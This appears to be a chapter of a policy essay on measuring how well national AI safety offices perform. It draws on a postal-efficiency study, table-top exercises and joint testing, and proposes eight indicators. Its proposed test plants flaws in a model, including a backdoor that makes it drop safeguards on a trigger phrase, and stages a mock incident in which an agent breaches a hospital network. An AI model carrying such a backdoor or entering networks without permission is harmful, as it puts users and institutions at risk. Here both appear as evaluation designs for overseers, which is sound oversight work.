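Between December 2010 and February 2011 they posted ten letters to each of 159 countries, two to each of its five largest cities. Each address had a real city and, where one existed, a real postcode, but an invented business and street. The envelopes carried a return address in New Hampshire and a request to send the letter back if it couldn't be delivered. Each envelope held a single sheet of paper, so that postal workers would find nothing worth stealing.

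All 159 countries had signed a convention that required them to return undeliverable letters within a month, with the United States paying for the return, so a poor country saved no postage by throwing them away. No one could demand a bribe, because the sender was abroad. The street had to be fictitious because a postman might have delivered a letter addressed to a real street to someone who lived there, and the researchers could not have distinguished that letter from one that was thrown away.

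They tracked returned letters until 4 February 2012. By then 59% of the letters had come back, 35% of them within three months of posting. All ten came back from 21 countries, including Canada, Norway and Japan but also Uruguay and Algeria. None came back from 16 countries, including Russia, Nigeria and Cambodia. High-income countries returned 85% on average and low-income countries 32%.

Even with a task this simple, the ranking depends on what the researchers measure. In Chong and colleagues' country results, Britain and France each returned nine letters, but France returned five within 90 days and Britain only two.

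Ten letters are also a small sample. A post office that returns 70% of such letters in the long run would return at least nine out of ten about 15% of the time. A gap of one or two letters between countries is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The comparison between rich and poor countries is more reliable because it uses hundreds of letters in each group.

### Letter boxes, databases and management

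To find out what distinguished efficient post offices, Chong and colleagues used a measure of output per worker. Before taking logarithms, it was roughly

output per worker = share of letters returned × total mail ÷ postal staff

Countries with more letter boxes per worker did better. So did countries whose postcode databases listed individual streets, because a sorting machine could then detect an invented street immediately. These two factors, together with a country's alphabet and its distance from the United States, accounted for about 30% of the variation.

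A one-standard-deviation improvement in the databases was associated with 155% more output per worker, compared with 55% for letter boxes. The letter-box result was significant only at the 10% level, and it usually disappeared once the researchers controlled for how professionally a country recruits and manages its officials. When they measured capital by post offices per person instead, they found no significant effect.

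A score one standard deviation higher on professional administration was associated with 108% more output per worker. Higher public pay had no clear association with output, although the data on postal workers' own pay covered only 25 countries. These results fit Fukuyama's advice to look at the quality of staff as well as the amount of money. But the study compares countries at one time, so it cannot establish that better management caused better service. Some of the management results also weakened when the researchers controlled for national income.

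Another concern is that the formula gives higher scores to countries that handle more mail per worker. Suppose two countries each return six letters out of ten, but one handles 100,000 items a year per worker and the other 10,000. The first counts as ten times as productive. Chong and colleagues included total mail because they expected each extra letter to be harder to return when a post office is busy, which is reasonable. But this means the regressions partly explain differences in how much mail people send, not just in how reliably the post office returns it.

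### What the letters measure and miss

The researchers mailed the undeliverable letters themselves, so they knew exactly how many each country had received. With enforcement counts, outsiders rarely know how many violations there were. No post office could improve its score by choosing easy letters, and none knew it was being scored.

Returning a letter is very easy, though. It requires no judgement and no company tries to prevent it, so Algeria's perfect score is poor evidence that the country could supervise a bank. Politicians also lose nothing when a letter is returned, which Chong and colleagues considered an advantage because it let them study productivity without politics. But politics is a large part of what an observer needs to know about an AI regulator, since an office that finds a dangerous model may still lack the will or permission to act.

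### Exercises that governments have already held

No one is known to have given several governments the same AI task and published how each did. The closest is a series of table-top exercises, in which officials talk through a simulated crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, a research institute, developed them with AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

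In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model the government had funded, for cyberattacks. In a second round, a rival model appeared with the same abilities, few safeguards and weights anyone could download, so the ministers could no longer contain the problem by pressuring one company.

The summary pools the three sessions and describes common difficulties instead of giving times or scores. Officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis when they could have been responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. Next time, the organisers could easily measure both problems by recording how many minutes each group took to agree that it faced a crisis, and whether it obtained any evidence that did not come from the developer.

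*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants who included senior American officials. Repeating one scenario shows how much the response depends on who takes part. If ten groups from the same country respond in ten different ways, a single session is weak evidence about the state's capacity.

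The testing bodies have worked on common tasks too. A network of ten of them, including the American, British and European ones, has held three joint exercises since November 2024. The most recent concerned AI agents, and AISI lists participants from every member but the United States. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The members divided up the work to improve their methods, so the results do not rank them. They have since agreed on guidance for automated tests in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which would help anyone designing a test for all ten.

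American agencies held a four-hour exercise with more than 50 experts in June 2024, according to CISA. They used a second exercise to test a draft plan for handling AI security incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* includes the scenario from the first, so another government could run the same exercise and compare results.

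The G7 offers the best opportunity for a comparison. On 18 May 2026 its financial authorities rehearsed a large cyberattack on all seven countries at once, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, and the Bank of Canada (2026) reports that they plan to hold such exercises more often and more consistently. In October, finance ministers approved drills specifically about frontier AI (Sellers, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, 2026), but they had not set a date (EconoTimes, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2026). These exercises are about coordination, so to compare the seven governments, the organisers would have to make each one decide what to do before it talked to the others.

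Governments can also reduce exercises to another count of activity. India held ten in June and July 2026, with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations, according to *India Steps Up Cyber Defence Against AI-Enabled Threats* (2026). These figures don't measure how well the teams performed.

### A timed test for AI offices

A fair equivalent of the letters would be to give every office the same unfamiliar model on the same day. The organisers would take a model with open weights, so that no office had to negotiate for access, and secretly plant ten flaws in it. One flaw might make the model drop its safeguards whenever a request contained a certain phrase. After two weeks, the organisers would record how many flaws each office had found, how many false alarms it had raised, and how soon it had sent a usable warning to a minister.

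The organisers would have to decide who pays for the compute. Giving every office the same compute allowance would test the skill of its staff, while letting each use its own machines, as each post office used its own sorting equipment, would test the whole office, including its funding. Running the test both ways would give an estimate of how much the funding adds.

The test could also include a mock incident. At an unannounced time within an agreed month, a cooperating developer would report that one of its agents had entered a hospital's network. The organisers would then measure how long the office took to request the right records, warn the hospital and judge how serious the incident was. The head of the office would have to know about the test in advance, to prevent staff from issuing a real order or frightening the public.

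Offices could still game such a test by assigning their best people to it, and the organisers would need new flaws every year. A good result also wouldn't show whether the office can get access to a closed model or would stand up to the company that made it, so ordinary records are needed to assess both.

### Eight indicators

The set below combines the timed test with seven figures that an office could compile from its own work.

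| Indicator | Source | Likely distortion | What to record if results are secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Money spent on frontier AI, specialist posts filled, compute used | accounts and staff lists | loans, vacant posts, shared machines | totals, rounded if necessary |
| 2. Days from requesting a model to getting access | the office's log, checked with developers | companies and politics cause much of the delay; the office may ask only willing companies | number of requests and refusals, median wait |
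| 3. Days from access to finished assessment | the office's log | rushed work | median and longest time, without model names |
| 4. Share of frontier releases assessed | an independent list of releases | quick tests with low token limits | number assessed at each level of thoroughness |
| 5. Share of repeated tests that give the same result | outside team reruns a random sample | both teams may share a blind spot | agreement rate, from a team with security clearance |
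| 6. Share of reported incidents with a finished inquiry | incident register | narrow definitions; better reporting lowers the share | totals by severity |
| 7. Share of serious findings followed by a fix, delay or restriction | developers' documents and retests | the office may report only what is easy to fix | number of findings and of confirmed changes |
| 8. Score and time in the common test | the organisers | rehearsal, picked staff | score and time, without the method |

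Indicator 4 depends on its list of releases. An office that compiles the list itself can leave out models it failed to test, so someone else should draw it up, using a rule fixed in advance. The rule also has to specify whether minor versions of a model count separately.

Measures of speed need a rule for unfinished work. Suppose an office completes five assessments in ten days each and never completes five harder ones. Its average for finished work is ten days, which looks excellent. Chong and colleagues solved the same problem by treating letters that never came back as if they had arrived on the last day of the study. If each unfinished assessment counts as 180 days, the office's average is 95 days.

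For inquiries, indicator 6 should cover only incidents reported at least six months earlier, so that an incident reported last week does not count against an office.

Indicator 7 comes closest to measuring an outcome, but it is the hardest to interpret because a developer may have planned the fix anyway. Recording the dates helps a little, because a change made two days after the office reported a flaw is better evidence of influence than one made five months later.

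Outsiders cannot judge the content of secret work, but they could still learn how much was done. A national audit office could inspect the files and certify the totals. The testing office could also publish a hash of each secret report, which is a short code computed from the text that cannot be used to read it. If the report became public years later, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the office had written those words at the time, though not whether the report was any good.

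None of the eight indicators measures autonomy directly, so the office should add a short statement of who controls its choice of models and its reports.

### How two states swap places

Suppose developers release 20 frontier models in a year, ten of which have a dangerous capability. State A spends $80 million and assesses six of them thoroughly. State B spends $10 million and assesses twelve with cheaper tests that use low token limits. Half the models in each state's sample are dangerous. State A identifies all three of its dangerous models, while State B identifies two of its six. State A's developers are uncooperative and fix only one model. State B has the legal power to require fixes, and its developers fix both of the models it identified.

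| Measure | State A | State B | Which looks stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $80 million | $10 million | A |
| Releases assessed | 6 of 20 (30%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | B |
| Budget per assessment | $13.3 million | $0.8 million | B |
| Dangerous models identified | 3 | 2 | A |
| Dangerous models wrongly cleared | 0 | 4 | A |
| Dangerous models fixed | 1 | 2 | B |

State B would identify more of the dangerous models than State A if its cheap tests caught at least four of the six it examined. Comparing their testing therefore depends on the detection rate, which neither budgets nor counts of assessments show. The common test with planted flaws would help to estimate that rate.

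State A never examined 14 models, seven of them dangerous, but its ministers know that those 14 were not examined. State B has told its ministers that ten models are safe when four of them are not. State B's false clearances are probably worse than State A's known gaps, because people act on them.

Combining the figures into one score would only hide the disagreement. Suppose an index gives the leading state 1 point for budget and 1 for coverage, and gives the other state a proportional share. State A then gets 1 for budget and 0.5 for coverage, and State B gets 0.125 and 1. If w is the weight on budget, the scores are

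State A = w + 0.5 × (1 − w)

State B = 0.125 × w + (1 − w)

The two states score equally when w, the index's weight on budget, is about 0.36. State A ranks first if the weight is higher, and State B ranks first if it is lower. No fact about either state determines the weight, so the eight indicators should stay separate.

### One indicator as a forecasting question

Indicator 4 is easier to forecast with a source that stays public when an office stops publishing. System cards, the documents in which developers credit outside testers, are one. A question for the British institute could be:

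*Of the system cards that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish for new models during 2027, will at least half name AISI as having tested the model before release?*

A forecasting platform would settle the question on 31 January 2028, using the cards as they stood that day. A card that covers several models would count once, and the question would be void if the three companies published fewer than six cards.

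A "no" would be ambiguous on its own. AISI might have become weaker, or companies might have shut it out, as Anthropic did before releasing Mythos 5.1, or stopped naming their testers. Asking the same question about the American centre would help narrow down the cause. If both bodies disappeared from the cards, the most likely reason would be a change in what companies disclose. If only AISI disappeared, the cause would more likely lie in AISI or its relations with the companies.

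### Testing the indicators with very few cases

To test whether the indicator set predicts performance, researchers could start with every office's figures for 31 December 2027 and publish in advance the later result they intend to predict. This could be the score in the common test two years later, or the number of days each government takes to issue useful advice after the next serious incident. The predictors should include the previous year's score, because a budget figure adds little to a forecast if past performance predicts just as well without it.

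To compare the offices' early and later rankings, researchers would normally use Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of offices and d is the difference between an office's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings match perfectly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Four offices can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so a useless indicator has a 1 in 24 chance, or about 4%, of matching the later ranking perfectly. Only a perfect match meets the usual 5% standard. Three of the other orders differ from the later ranking only by a swap of two neighbouring offices, which gives ρ = 0.8. A useless indicator therefore has a 4 in 24 chance, or about 17%, of reaching at least 0.8.

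Testing all eight indicators makes luck more likely still. If they were independent, the chance that at least one useless indicator would match perfectly is

1 − (23 ÷ 24)⁸ ≈ 29%

If researchers test all eight indicators and report the one that performs best, there is a good chance that its result is a coincidence. They should therefore name one main indicator before testing.

More offices would help a great deal. AISI lists ten members of the testing network, and ten offices can be ranked in more than 3.6 million orders. With ten offices, a correlation of 0.6 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. But the ten include Kenya and the United States, which differ in many ways besides their AI offices. The pandemic studies covered far more countries and still could not fully separate preparedness from wealth.

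Repeating the common test every year would allow researchers to compare each office with itself over time, as Lohse and colleagues did with the SEC. They could check whether an office's results change after its budget rises or its best engineers leave. Testing ten offices for five years would give 50 results, but these would provide less information than results from 50 separate offices, because an office that does well one year will usually do well the next.
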